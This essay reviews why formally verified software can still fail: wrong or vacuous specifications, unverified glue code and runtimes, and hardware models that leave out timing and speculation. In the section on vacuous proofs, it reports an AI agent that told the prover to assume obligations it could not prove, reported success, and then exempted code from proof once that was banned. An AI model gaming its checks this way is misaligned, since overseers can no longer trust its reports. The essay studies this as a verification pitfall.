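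Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, though the theorem did not cover the encoding at all. For FrodoKEM, the agents had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows and reads of uninitialized memory. Code that stores the wrong number of bits can still be free of such errors. A proof of functional correctness could have caught the fault, but only if its specification gave the right number of bits for each version, and in this project an agent would have written that specification too.

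The second fault was in SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. SSH derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. Every proof obligation passed, and the handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, appeared to work because it does not depend on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed. Testing the agent's program against itself would not have revealed the fault, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

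### Payment code as its own specification

Most business software has no published standard to check against. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Jean-Jacques Dubray (2026) tried to take the specification from the code itself. Dubray runs a restaurant near Seattle, and Claude models wrote its payment system, which has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix in agreement. He took the requirements from the code's comments and safeguards. For example, the register must not lose a successful charge, and a canceled sale must not cost the customer anything.

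Dubray then checked a hand-built model of the system with the model checker TLC. The requirements held under the failures that the programmers had planned for, such as lost messages, but failed under each of five further failures that Dubray switched on one at a time. The study found seven gaps in all, some of them by running the code in tests. In the most serious one, a staff member cancels a sale while the register's request is still on its way to Finix. The cancellation has no effect because there is no payment yet. Finix then creates the payment, and the customer can still tap a card. If they do, the register shows a canceled sale although the customer has paid.

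Another gap concerned partial approvals, in which a bank approves less than the full amount. The code rejected these while it waited for the customer's card, but not during a cancellation or a later recovery. In each of two test runs, the unmodified code recorded a $16.80 charge against a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. The runs used a program that emulates Finix, so they involved no real customers or sales.

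The code was therefore precise enough to reveal where it contradicted its developers' intentions, but it could not reveal a mistake they had made consistently. When the register sends the same payment request twice, Finix returns an error that identifies the existing payment. The code looked for the identifier in a field that the real response does not contain, and the emulator put it in the same field. A single request to Finix's own test environment exposed this mistake, which had made an entire recovery procedure unreachable.

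Another requirement was missing from both the model and the code. An early draft of the repair issued refunds automatically, until the owner objected that this would let every employee issue refunds. The study's independence is also limited, because Dubray designed the programming pattern that the system uses, and Claude models wrote the code and carried out the audit.

### Vacuous proofs

A vacuous proof needs no mistake in the conclusion. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, an article from the verification company Runtime Verification, take an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. An AI system had to translate this deliberately wrong piece of arithmetic into Lean:

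> If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The correct result is 45, because 3ˣ = 5 and 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. But the AI system declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since the powers of three are 1, 3, 9 and so on. The theorem therefore applies to no value of *x*, so Lean accepts a proof of it. Lean would also accept a proof that the result is 52 or any other number.

Such theorems also appear in the benchmarks researchers use to measure AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks. Its automated tools raised 4,833 findings, of which 398 had defects that a machine could confirm. The confirmed defects include vacuous theorems, false statements with counterexamples, and unsound axioms. Corrected subsets of the benchmarks showed that the defects had raised some scores and lowered others.

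An AI system that gets credit for finished proofs has a reason to add convenient assumptions. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some obligations inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. After a human reviewer noticed and Philipp prohibited these commands, the agent marked large parts of the code as exempt from proof.

None of this requires a fault in the proof checker. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Violeta Hernández distinguishes proofs that make the system accept a false statement from proofs of the wrong statement.

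A programming contest shows how hard it can be to keep such statements out. In zkSecurity's *zk.golf*, the security firm zkSecurity invites people and AI systems to write the cheapest possible zero-knowledge circuit for a task, with a Lean proof that it is correct. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs, and the circuit is the set of equations that describes the computation. Let *P*(*x*) be the assumptions about an input *x*, *C*(*x*, *w*) the circuit's equations with the remaining values *w* filled in, and *S*(*x*, *w*) the specification. Entrants have to prove two theorems:

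> Soundness: for every *x* and *w*, if *P*(*x*) and *C*(*x*, *w*) hold, then *S*(*x*, *w*) holds.
>
> Completeness: for every *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds, then some *w* satisfies *C*(*x*, *w*).

If soundness were the only requirement, a circuit with a single unsatisfiable equation, such as 1 = 0, would meet it, because nobody could use that circuit to prove anything, true or false. The completeness requirement excludes this circuit.

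Outside the contest, many verification projects omit completeness. Zero-knowledge virtual machines, which prove that whole programs ran correctly, are to become part of the Ethereum blockchain. zkSecurity reports that proofs about these machines' circuits have so far covered almost nothing but soundness, so a machine that wrongly rejects valid computations could still pass verification. A review published by the Ethereum Foundation found that one project had claimed "correctness" when the accurate claim was "soundness" of certain instructions.

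Completeness does not help if *P*(*x*) is always false, because both theorems then hold for any circuit, even one with no equations. A contestant called QED Audit may have won the top places this way. The account comes from a short, second-hand news item, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, whose writer is unsure of the mechanism. zkSecurity wrote the assumptions for each task, so the contestant would also have needed a way to add another. Without confirmation from the organizers or the contestant, the episode is better treated as a plausible loophole than as an established failure.

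### Testing a specification

The simplest check is to compare what the specification requires, or what the program produces, with correct outputs obtained from an independent source. This works well for cryptography, where standards bodies publish test vectors, and it caught the FrodoKEM fault. But it covers only the listed inputs, so testing just the smallest version would have missed the fault. It is also a weak test of secrecy, because an attacker can act in ways that no list of inputs and outputs describes. Tests against other people's software, such as the SSH test with OpenSSH, extend the check to whole exchanges between programs.

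Engineers can also break a program on purpose and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not rule out that fault. Dubray used the same idea to check the tests. Correct specifications matched all 101 recorded steps of the payment system. When Dubray deleted one rule from a specification, exactly the three steps meant to exercise that rule failed. However, introducing faults on purpose finds only the omissions that someone thinks to try. Nobody could have tested the 2005 model of WPA2 with a client that installs its key twice, because the model had no installation step to repeat. Breaking the program also does not reveal a misreading of a standard that the program and the specification share.

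Engineers can check for vacuous proofs by finding one realistic case that satisfies all the assumptions, or by using a solver to try to derive a contradiction from them. Either check would have exposed the theorem about 3ˣ. But consistent assumptions can still exclude the cases that matter. The 1989 analysis would have passed both checks, because many sessions between honest users satisfy its assumptions.

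A second specification, written independently, can expose misreadings when the two disagree, but independence is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program from the same requirements and ran each on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. AI systems may share even more faults, because they learn from the same texts. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol. The formal model passed every check, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. Dubray's emulator had the same weakness, since it came from the same author and the same family of AI models as the code it tested.

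Expert review is the only one of these checks that compares a specification directly with its purpose, but it takes time. zkSecurity's *ZK/SEC Quarterly* (2026) mentions a three-week audit of one formal verification, Ironwood. Succinct, a company that makes zero-knowledge software, wrote a document to help reviewers with its VEIL protocol. AI systems had produced most of the formal proof, and Dalal, Hemo and colleagues warn in *VEIL* that only people can check whether the Lean statements match the original paper. AI reviewers are not yet a reliable substitute. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

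Experts also overlook things that their whole field takes for granted. The Needham–Schroeder protocol had been public for 17 years when Lowe published his attack, and the 2005 proof about WPA2 had been public for 12 years when KRACK appeared. Verification specialists have no knowledge of some requirements, such as the restaurant owner's rule about refunds, so the people who run a system need to take part in the review.

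### Errors found before the proof is finished

Defenders of formal methods reply that a specification is worth writing even if it is incomplete and nobody finishes the proof. To write one, an engineer has to decide what should happen in cases that ordinary documentation leaves open. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a queue that several programs use at once, which requires decisions such as which operations happen in a single step and whether a request for memory can fail. They report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean and sometimes into the modeling language TLA+. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order of events.

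The older cases also support the reply. The 1989 analysis missed Lowe's attack but found the problem with outdated public keys, and Lowe found the attack using a formal model. In the payment study, one of the seven gaps became apparent while Dubray was still building the model.

These results are good reasons for developers to write specifications, but they are weaker evidence for users, because a list of repaired bugs does not show how many remain. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, acknowledge that a run like Cherny's does not yet show whether the code is correct, though they consider it very effective at finding bugs.

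## Unverified code around a verified core

Even when the specification is right, the proof helps users only if it covers the code they run. The survey of deployed systems found that most verified programs contain or depend on code that the proof does not cover.

### The parts of a verified system

A storage server receives requests over a network, saves data to disk and sends back answers. Its developers can prove theorems about the core, which decides how to answer each request. But the server also needs at least six other parts, and the theorems describe its real behavior only if all of them work as the proof assumes.

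| Part | What it does | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Glue code | Carries data between the core and the network or disk | Messages and files arrive as the model describes |
| Parser | Turns incoming bytes into data the core can use | Malformed input never reaches the core |
| Language runtime | Supplies memory and access to files | The core gets the memory it asks for |
| Compiler | Translates source code into machine code | The translation preserves the program's meaning |
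| Build scripts | Run the proof checker and then the compiler | A failed proof stops the build |
| Configuration | Selects options and components | The verified component is the one in use |

Some developers document this boundary publicly. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, states that its Lean theorems cover a single-user version of the system. It also lists ten differences between the Lean model and what it represents, and separates the checked theorems from results proved only on paper.

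### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, checking both the verified code and the unverified code around it. Each prototype runs on several servers. IronFleet implements Paxos and Verdi implements Raft, protocols that let a group of servers agree on the order of requests and so act like a single machine. Chapar stores data and is supposed never to show a client an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the message it answers.

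The researchers read the code and documentation to identify each system's assumptions about its environment, then tested those assumptions. They built a tool that causes network and disk problems an operating system permits, such as duplicated packets and incomplete writes. They also checked each system for bugs found in the others and for bugs known from unverified systems.

They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in or around the glue code, two in specifications and three in verification tools. Five of the 11 concerned communication, three concerned the disk and three concerned limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 could make servers crash or hang.

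One of the disk bugs made Verdi lose data. A Verdi server records every event in a log. After each 1,000 events, it saves its complete state in a snapshot file and empties the log. Suppose a server has handled 5,000 events, so the snapshot covers the first 4,000 and the log holds the last 1,000.

1. The server begins a new snapshot by emptying the old snapshot file.
2. It crashes before it has written the new snapshot to disk.
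3. When it restarts, it finds the last 1,000 events in the log but has no record of the first 4,000.

Other servers still hold copies, but Raft's guarantees depend on each server keeping a record of what it has confirmed. The developers had assumed that a snapshot update happens either completely or not at all. The fix is to keep the old file until the new one is safely on disk.

Chapar had a similar mismatch with the network. Its algorithms need reliable delivery, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated update could therefore replace a newer value with an older one.

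Another Verdi bug shows that verified code can crash. When a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that Coq had generated from verified code called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

The most alarming tool bug was in the script that built IronFleet. The script read the verifier's summary, which reported no errors, but not a later message that the prover had crashed, so it compiled the program as if the proof had succeeded. This happened in practice because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which kept the prover from starting. The script would have accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The researchers found no bugs in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs.

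The specification bugs resemble those in the previous section. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that stops IronFleet from executing a repeated request twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about this gap but did not consider it a bug, because they thought applications could handle repeated requests themselves. The other specification bug was in a Chapar test program, which checked a condition that was always true at that point.

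The researchers searched for protocol bugs in the three systems for more than eight months and found none. They also sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over one year in four unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are mostly much larger and have many more users and features. They attribute the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems to the redundancy that verification adds. A verified part can violate its intended properties only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier, whereas a single mistake in the glue code is enough to cause a violation.

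The study covers only three systems, and the researchers did not look for bugs in the operating system or hardware. That partly explains why all the bugs they found were close to the boundary of the verified code. Comparing the three systems is more informative, since IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and the researchers found no glue-code bugs in it.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

lean-zip is a newer case, in which AI wrote both the code and the proofs. Its starting point was zlib, a compression library that countless systems use. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved this theorem about it:

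> For every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, and every compression level *l*: decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

The theorem covers the new Lean program, not the C library that people already use. It applies only to compressed data that lean-zip produced, so it does not establish what happens when someone opens a damaged or malicious file. A compressor and decompressor that copied the data unchanged would also satisfy it, so evidence that lean-zip handles the real zlib format has to come from its other theorems and the tests.

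In April 2026 a tester used a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip, that is, to run it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watch for faults. According to the tester's post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was perfect and give up. The tester also removed an option to use the original C library instead of the Lean code. With that option, whether the verified code runs at all depends on the configuration.

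Sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is a good result for a program that reads complicated binary files, but it is weak evidence for the theorem, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, whether or not the programmer proves anything. The tester also did not report checking whether data came back unchanged after compression and decompression, and did not fuzz the C library for comparison.

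The fuzzers did find a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory it has reserved, in Lean's C++ runtime. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime added the size of a short header to the number of bytes requested. For an extremely large request, the sum exceeded the largest number the machine can represent and wrapped around to a small one. The runtime then reserved a tiny block but allowed the program to read far more data into it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug. A compiled program could therefore behave in ways that no theorem about the source code describes, although the bug did not make the theorem false.

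The second fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser took the size of the compressed data from the header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A false header could make the program run out of memory and crash, a form of denial of service. The standard program *unzip* makes this check. No theorems covered the archive parser even in the original version, although the tester had described the stripped-down code as purely verified.

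Lean's developers repaired the runtime quickly. The release notes for version 4.29.1, dated April 14, describe checks on the arithmetic wherever the runtime reserves memory (Lean, 2026), and the same repair is listed for the older 4.28 series (Lean, 2026). An oversized request now causes an out-of-memory error instead of an overflow. This removes the memory corruption but does not add the missing size check to lean-zip's parser.

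### Whether the guarantee misled users

Critics of the lean-zip announcement argue that users run the whole program, so a fault in any part is a fault in the verified product. Someone whose server crashes on a malicious archive gains little from a correct compression algorithm. The publicity also encouraged people to expect more than the theorem covers. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

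Defenders reply that the proved part withstood the attack and that neither repair requires changing the theorem. They add that the proof showed where to look, since anyone who knew which files had theorems could have gone straight to the archive parser and the runtime.

Readers of the 2017 study had a similar argument on a system-safety mailing list. José Miguel Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that a summary of the 16 bugs could mislead if it didn't mention that the study had found no protocol bugs. Derek Jones (2017) replied under the same title that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same resources on other techniques. Neither Fonseca and colleagues nor the lean-zip tester made that comparison.

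The critics have the better case on the wording. "Every possible input" is accurate, up to the size limit, for data that someone compresses and then decompresses, but most people would take it to include every file that lean-zip might open. De Moura printed the theorem in full and acknowledged a real gap between this result and a fully verified set of software. A specialist could work out from this what the proof does not cover, but an ordinary user could not, so the fifth premise failed here along with the second. The defenders are right about the engineering, because the result narrows down where the remaining faults can be.

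### Proving more of the system

Developers can extend a proof to code that people already use. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) does this for parts of liblzma, a compression library written in C. AI agents completed 22 proofs about the C code, while people kept control of the models and specifications. The work also exposed a case where the code's behavior is undefined under the C standard. The proofs still rely on preconditions and on imported contracts, which are assumptions about functions the verified code calls.

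A proof about the compiled program also removes the compiler from the trusted base. seL4 has such a proof, but the method is hard to apply to other software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that hand-optimized machine instructions compute the same results as functions written in Lean. The attempt worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor several AI models could extend it to larger ones. Speed is a practical reason to want proofs about hand-optimized code. The same programmer's experimental decompressor in Lean was ten times slower than the standard program, and a gap like that tempts users to choose the unverified version.

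Proofs can extend below the compiled program to the design of the processor. *Granite* (2026) verifies such a design, but its trusted base still includes the Rocq kernel, models of memory and the outside world, about 700 lines that describe part of the RISC-V instruction set, and the program that prints the finished circuit in a hardware language.

With a verified compiler, developers don't need a separate proof for each compiled program. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert and places none in the verified parts, which fits the Csmith results. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. The paper therefore recommends checking CompCert's description of assembly language against real processors. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents ported the compiler to Lean in six weeks. Lean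 translates programs into C, which is then compiled to machine code, so a verified C compiler could handle the second step. Users would still have to trust the translation from Lean to C and the C++ runtime, where the overflow was.

A smaller runtime leaves less code to inspect, and developers can sometimes bypass part of the usual toolchain. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert, a verified program that adds random noise to statistics to protect the privacy of the people in the data. According to slides from Lean (2026), a custom tool extracts the deployed code from the Lean source, so the code does not pass through the Lean compiler. The extraction tool replaces the compiler in the trusted base, so the change helps only if the tool is simpler or better tested.

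Developers can also verify the glue code and the parser. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that proofs about communication would have prevented nearly half of the glue-code bugs. De Moura argues that verified components combine safely because each has a proof against a shared specification. This works only if each component guarantees everything the next one assumes. Verdi's disk code would have needed a theorem about crashes during a write, and that theorem would have relied on a model of how disks behave.

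### Testing what remains

Fuzzing the boundary takes less work than proving it correct, since the glue code, specifications and auxiliary tools are often only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It injects network and disk errors, disables parts of a program to see whether the proof still succeeds, and gives the verifier false statements that it should reject. The toolkit missed the stack overflow in Verdi because none of its tests exhausted the stack.

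Developers can test a verifier's trusted base in the same way if they have an independent program to compare it with. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a tool that translates small programs for the Linux kernel into Rust and checks that the translation behaves the same. The check relies on a component that turns each machine instruction into a logical formula. The developers compared this component with a separate interpreter on 200 random inputs for each of 43 instructions. The only discrepancy came from a bug in the interpreter. Such tests leave the component in the trusted base and can miss an error that appears only for rare values or that both programs share.

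## When the mathematical model leaves out the real machine

Even a proof that covers all the running code describes how that code behaves in a mathematical model of the machine and its environment. The third premise is that the model matches reality. Engineers can usually repair a mismatch once they know about it, but this is harder when the mismatch involves undocumented hardware behavior or people who act differently from the people in the model.

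### Binary search and 32-bit integers

Binary search finds a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range of positions where the number could be. The program stores the ends of that range as *low* and *high*, and looks at the position halfway between them:

> *mid* = (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down

If the number at *mid* is too small, the search continues to the right of *mid*, and if it is too large, to the left. The correctness proof relies on *mid* always lying between *low* and *high*. This is obvious for mathematical integers, because the average of two numbers lies between them.

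A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If *low* and *high* are both 1.5 billion, their sum wraps around to 3,000,000,000 − 2³² = −1,294,967,296. The program then sets *mid* to −647,483,648, which is not a valid array position. In Java the program stops with an error, and in C the result is unpredictable.

Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that this fault was in the version Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested for his book *Programming Pearls*, where it went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had made the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The fault appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book.

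One repair is to compute *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2, in which no intermediate result is larger than *high*. The repair that Bloch first proposed for C and C++ also had a gap in its machine model, because it relied on the result of an overflow that the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. But Bentley had tested his program, and only a test with an enormous array would have exposed the fault. A machine model with 32-bit integers would have exposed it on any computer, because the prover would have had to show that *low* + *high* never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and that proof fails. Verifiers such as Verus now check for this kind of overflow automatically.

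### Fetzer's argument that no proof can guarantee a running program

If the only problem were integers of the wrong size, better models would solve it. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that no model could close the gap completely. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
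2. A running program is a physical process, and people can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience.
3. Knowledge from experience is never certain.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

The article caused an uproar among computer scientists. Ten of them argued in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because verification researchers did not claim to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made that claim. Taken literally, Hoare's words do state the position Fetzer attacked. In the passage, which the logician Jon Barwise quotes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Hoare wrote that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by "purely deductive reasoning".

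William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but they argued that the difference is too small to matter. If it did matter, they said, no mathematical model of anything physical would be useful, and physical science would be impossible. John Dobson and Brian Randell replied that a proof is evidence that a program will work, even though it cannot be the reason the program works.

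Barwise accused both camps of sometimes confusing a model with the thing it represents, but he saw no reason to doubt a proof about a computer more than any other piece of applied mathematics. He thought models of computers were better than most because engineers build computers to behave in a particular way.

Fetzer's conclusion survives these replies, but it is modest. Verification can't give certainty about a physical machine, and neither can testing or any other method. His argument doesn't show that a proof is weak evidence, and he later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The argument also doesn't help estimate how likely a particular machine model is to be wrong, which someone relying on the proof needs to know.

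### The moonrise of 1960

Three years before Fetzer's article, Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gave a more practical reason for doubt. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar's designers had not anticipated reflections from the rising moon, which it had picked up. The officers in charge judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. In another account, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a Canadian air marshal had the warning checked before anyone acted.

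Cantwell Smith argued that designers model the world by deciding which of its features matter, and write both the specification and the program in terms of those features. A correctness proof shows that the program and the specification agree, but it doesn't show that the model fits the world. He therefore wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. A proof that the warning system was correct would not have revealed that its designers had left the moon out of their model.

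He did not blame the designers for simplifying, because a model that left nothing out would be useless. His other, more mundane examples involve traffic lights. Some detect cars by their metal and so miss bicycles. He also saw cross traffic get a green light while a tractor was still in the middle of the intersection, because the tractor was slower than the vehicles in the model.

Simulation can't expose what the model leaves out, because programmers build the simulation from the same model. Only use in the real world can reveal what everyone missed, and nobody could test a missile-defense system in a real nuclear war. Cantwell Smith's claim that correctness never concerns the world applies only to the theorem. Engineers can gather separate evidence that the model is accurate through measurement and experience, but this evidence mostly covers the conditions they thought to examine.

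### What the seL4 proofs assume about hardware

The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 have published what they assume about the machine. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code, with a similar amount for other processors, and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
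- The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data.
- No device overwrites the kernel's memory. Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor.
- For the confidentiality theorem only, the model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The developers also say that the part of the proof about virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's memory, depends partly on their having identified all the necessary conditions by hand.

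Some of these assumptions can fail on commercial hardware. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows. A program could therefore change data it has no authority to write, even if seL4 enforces every rule in its specification.

The developers say that the last assumption is false, because the model does not include timing. They said so in slides from NICTA (2013), the research organization where they worked, years before the problem made headlines.

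### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit speculative execution and use timing to read secret data. When a processor has to wait for the data that determines which instruction comes next, it predicts the next instruction and keeps executing. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data the discarded instructions loaded into the cache stays there.

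Suppose a program checks that a position *i* lies inside an array *A*, and then reads entry 512 × *A*[*i*] of a second array *B*, which the attacker can also read. One version of Spectre works like this:

1. The attacker runs the program many times with valid positions, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker removes *B* and the length of *A* from the cache, and supplies a position far outside *A* where a secret byte is stored. Say its value is 83.
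3. While the processor waits for the length of *A*, it predicts that the check will succeed. It reads the secret and loads entry 512 × 83 of *B* into the cache.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the secret, but the entry of *B* stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. The one for 83 is much faster than the others, so the secret is 83.

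In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program tries to read the operating system's memory, so the attack doesn't need a suitable victim program. The processor rejects the read, but on affected chips it does so only after later instructions have speculatively used the forbidden value and left a trace in the cache.

A proof based on the instruction set, the published description of what each instruction does, cannot detect either leak. In such a model, a state *s* consists of the contents of registers and memory, and *next*(*s*) is the state after the next step. Write *s* ≈ *t* if two states look the same to the attacker's program. In simplified form, a confidentiality theorem like seL4's is then:

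> If *s* ≈ *t*, then *next*(*s*) ≈ *next*(*t*).

A real processor also has hidden contents *c* in its caches and predictors, and a step takes a certain time, *time*(*s*, *c*). If a secret has affected the hidden contents, so that they are *c* in one case and *d* in the other, the attacker may find:

> *s* ≈ *t*, but *time*(*s*, *c*) ≠ *time*(*t*, *d*)

The theorem is still true because it includes neither the hidden contents nor the time. The processor also conforms to its instruction set, which specifies the results of instructions but not how long they take.

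Spectre weakens the reply that Bevier, Smith and Young gave to Fetzer. They argued that real logic gates are very close to ideal ones, but Spectre works even if every gate computes exactly what it should. The model was inaccurate because it left out speculative execution. The same omission limits proofs that cryptographic code never uses secrets to choose which memory it reads, because a processor may speculatively follow a path that the model rules out. In 2020 Sunjay Cauligi and colleagues published a machine model that includes speculative steps, so programmers can prove the property for those paths too. Such proofs depend on an accurate account of how a processor speculates.

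### How seL4's developers responded

Both attacks affected seL4. CSIRO's *Crisis*, a post by seL4's developers at the Australian research agency, states that one program on seL4 could definitely use Spectre against another, and that the kernel was also vulnerable. The developers prepared a Meltdown patch like the one for Linux and expected it to slow seL4 down. They planned to counter one version of Spectre by letting programs ask the kernel to clear the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses which way a program will go. The kernel could not help directly against the version described above, so programmers would have to add barriers to their own code.

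Verification accidentally helped a little. seL4's developers had written it in a subset of C that they could reason about. The subset excludes function pointers, and CSIRO thought their absence might protect the kernel from one kind of Spectre attack. Another small kernel, Muen, escaped Meltdown because its developers, to keep the design simple, had relied on a single isolation mechanism that the attack doesn't break.

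Gernot Heiser, who leads work on seL4, separated the two problems. Heiser (2019), in *Time Protection*, called timing channels a "known unknown" for decades and speculation an "unknown unknown" until recently. His group had already been working on timing channels. In *Time Protection* (2018), Qian Ge and colleagues argued that an operating system should isolate programs in time as well as in memory, and built a version of seL4 that does so. It has three main mechanisms:

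- It gives each program its own part of the large caches, which are big enough to divide.
- It resets the small caches and predictors inside the processor core whenever it switches to another program.
- It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the duration of the reset could itself reveal what the previous program did.

These mechanisms blocked many leaks, but only where the hardware allowed it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no instruction for resetting many parts of the core. Some of those parts could not be switched off either, so some leaks could not be closed. Trustworthy Systems therefore calls, on its *Time Protection* project page, for a new contract between hardware and software that specifies what an operating system can rely on to control timing.

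Processors based on the open RISC-V instruction set have come closest. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Nils Wistoff and colleagues observe that memory protection alone no longer isolates programs. Wistoff's group at ETH Zurich has added an instruction, fence.t, that resets the core. According to Sison, the group's RISC-V platform now also waits until a fixed time and has a large cache that the operating system can divide flexibly and clear in parts. The company PlanV plans to verify the implementation of fence.t, which would replace part of the assumption about hardware with a proof about the processor's design.

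The proof of time protection for seL4 is unfinished. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) told the seL4 Summit in September 2026 that the team was still working on the proof for the kernel's abstract model, which comes before the proof for the C code. The team first tried to record every memory address that the kernel touches. But many existing proofs relied on certain steps changing nothing, and those steps now changed the record. More than 685 failures remained after the first repairs, so the team switched to proving that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. The work also stopped for a time when a grant ran out, and restarted in 2025 with German funding.

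More than eight years after Spectre became public, seL4's confidentiality theorem still doesn't cover timing. When the team completes the new proof, it will apply only to processors that meet the new contract.

### ACAS X and the behavior of pilots

Models of aircraft also have to describe pilots, who, unlike hardware, don't follow a design that somebody could write down. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, which airliners have carried for decades. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. It looks up this advice in a large table that engineers computed in advance, so nobody can check the advice by following a short set of rules.

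In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out formulas for the situations in which each piece of advice is safe, and proved them in KeYmaera, a proof tool for systems that combine software with physical motion. Advice is safe if the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The aircraft approach each other in a straight line at constant horizontal speed.
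- The other aircraft does not change its vertical speed.
- The pilot reacts within a set delay, then accelerates at a set rate or faster until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on assumptions about how pilots respond. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will be within 500 feet horizontally in 12 seconds. The collision avoidance system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A common assumption is that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it needs to reach the advised speed and 97 feet in the remaining 3.9 seconds, for a total of 136 feet, which is enough to avoid a near collision. If the pilot takes eight seconds to react, the aircraft gains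 only 61 feet, which counts as a near collision. If the other aircraft starts an identical climb at the same moment, the vertical gap stays at zero.

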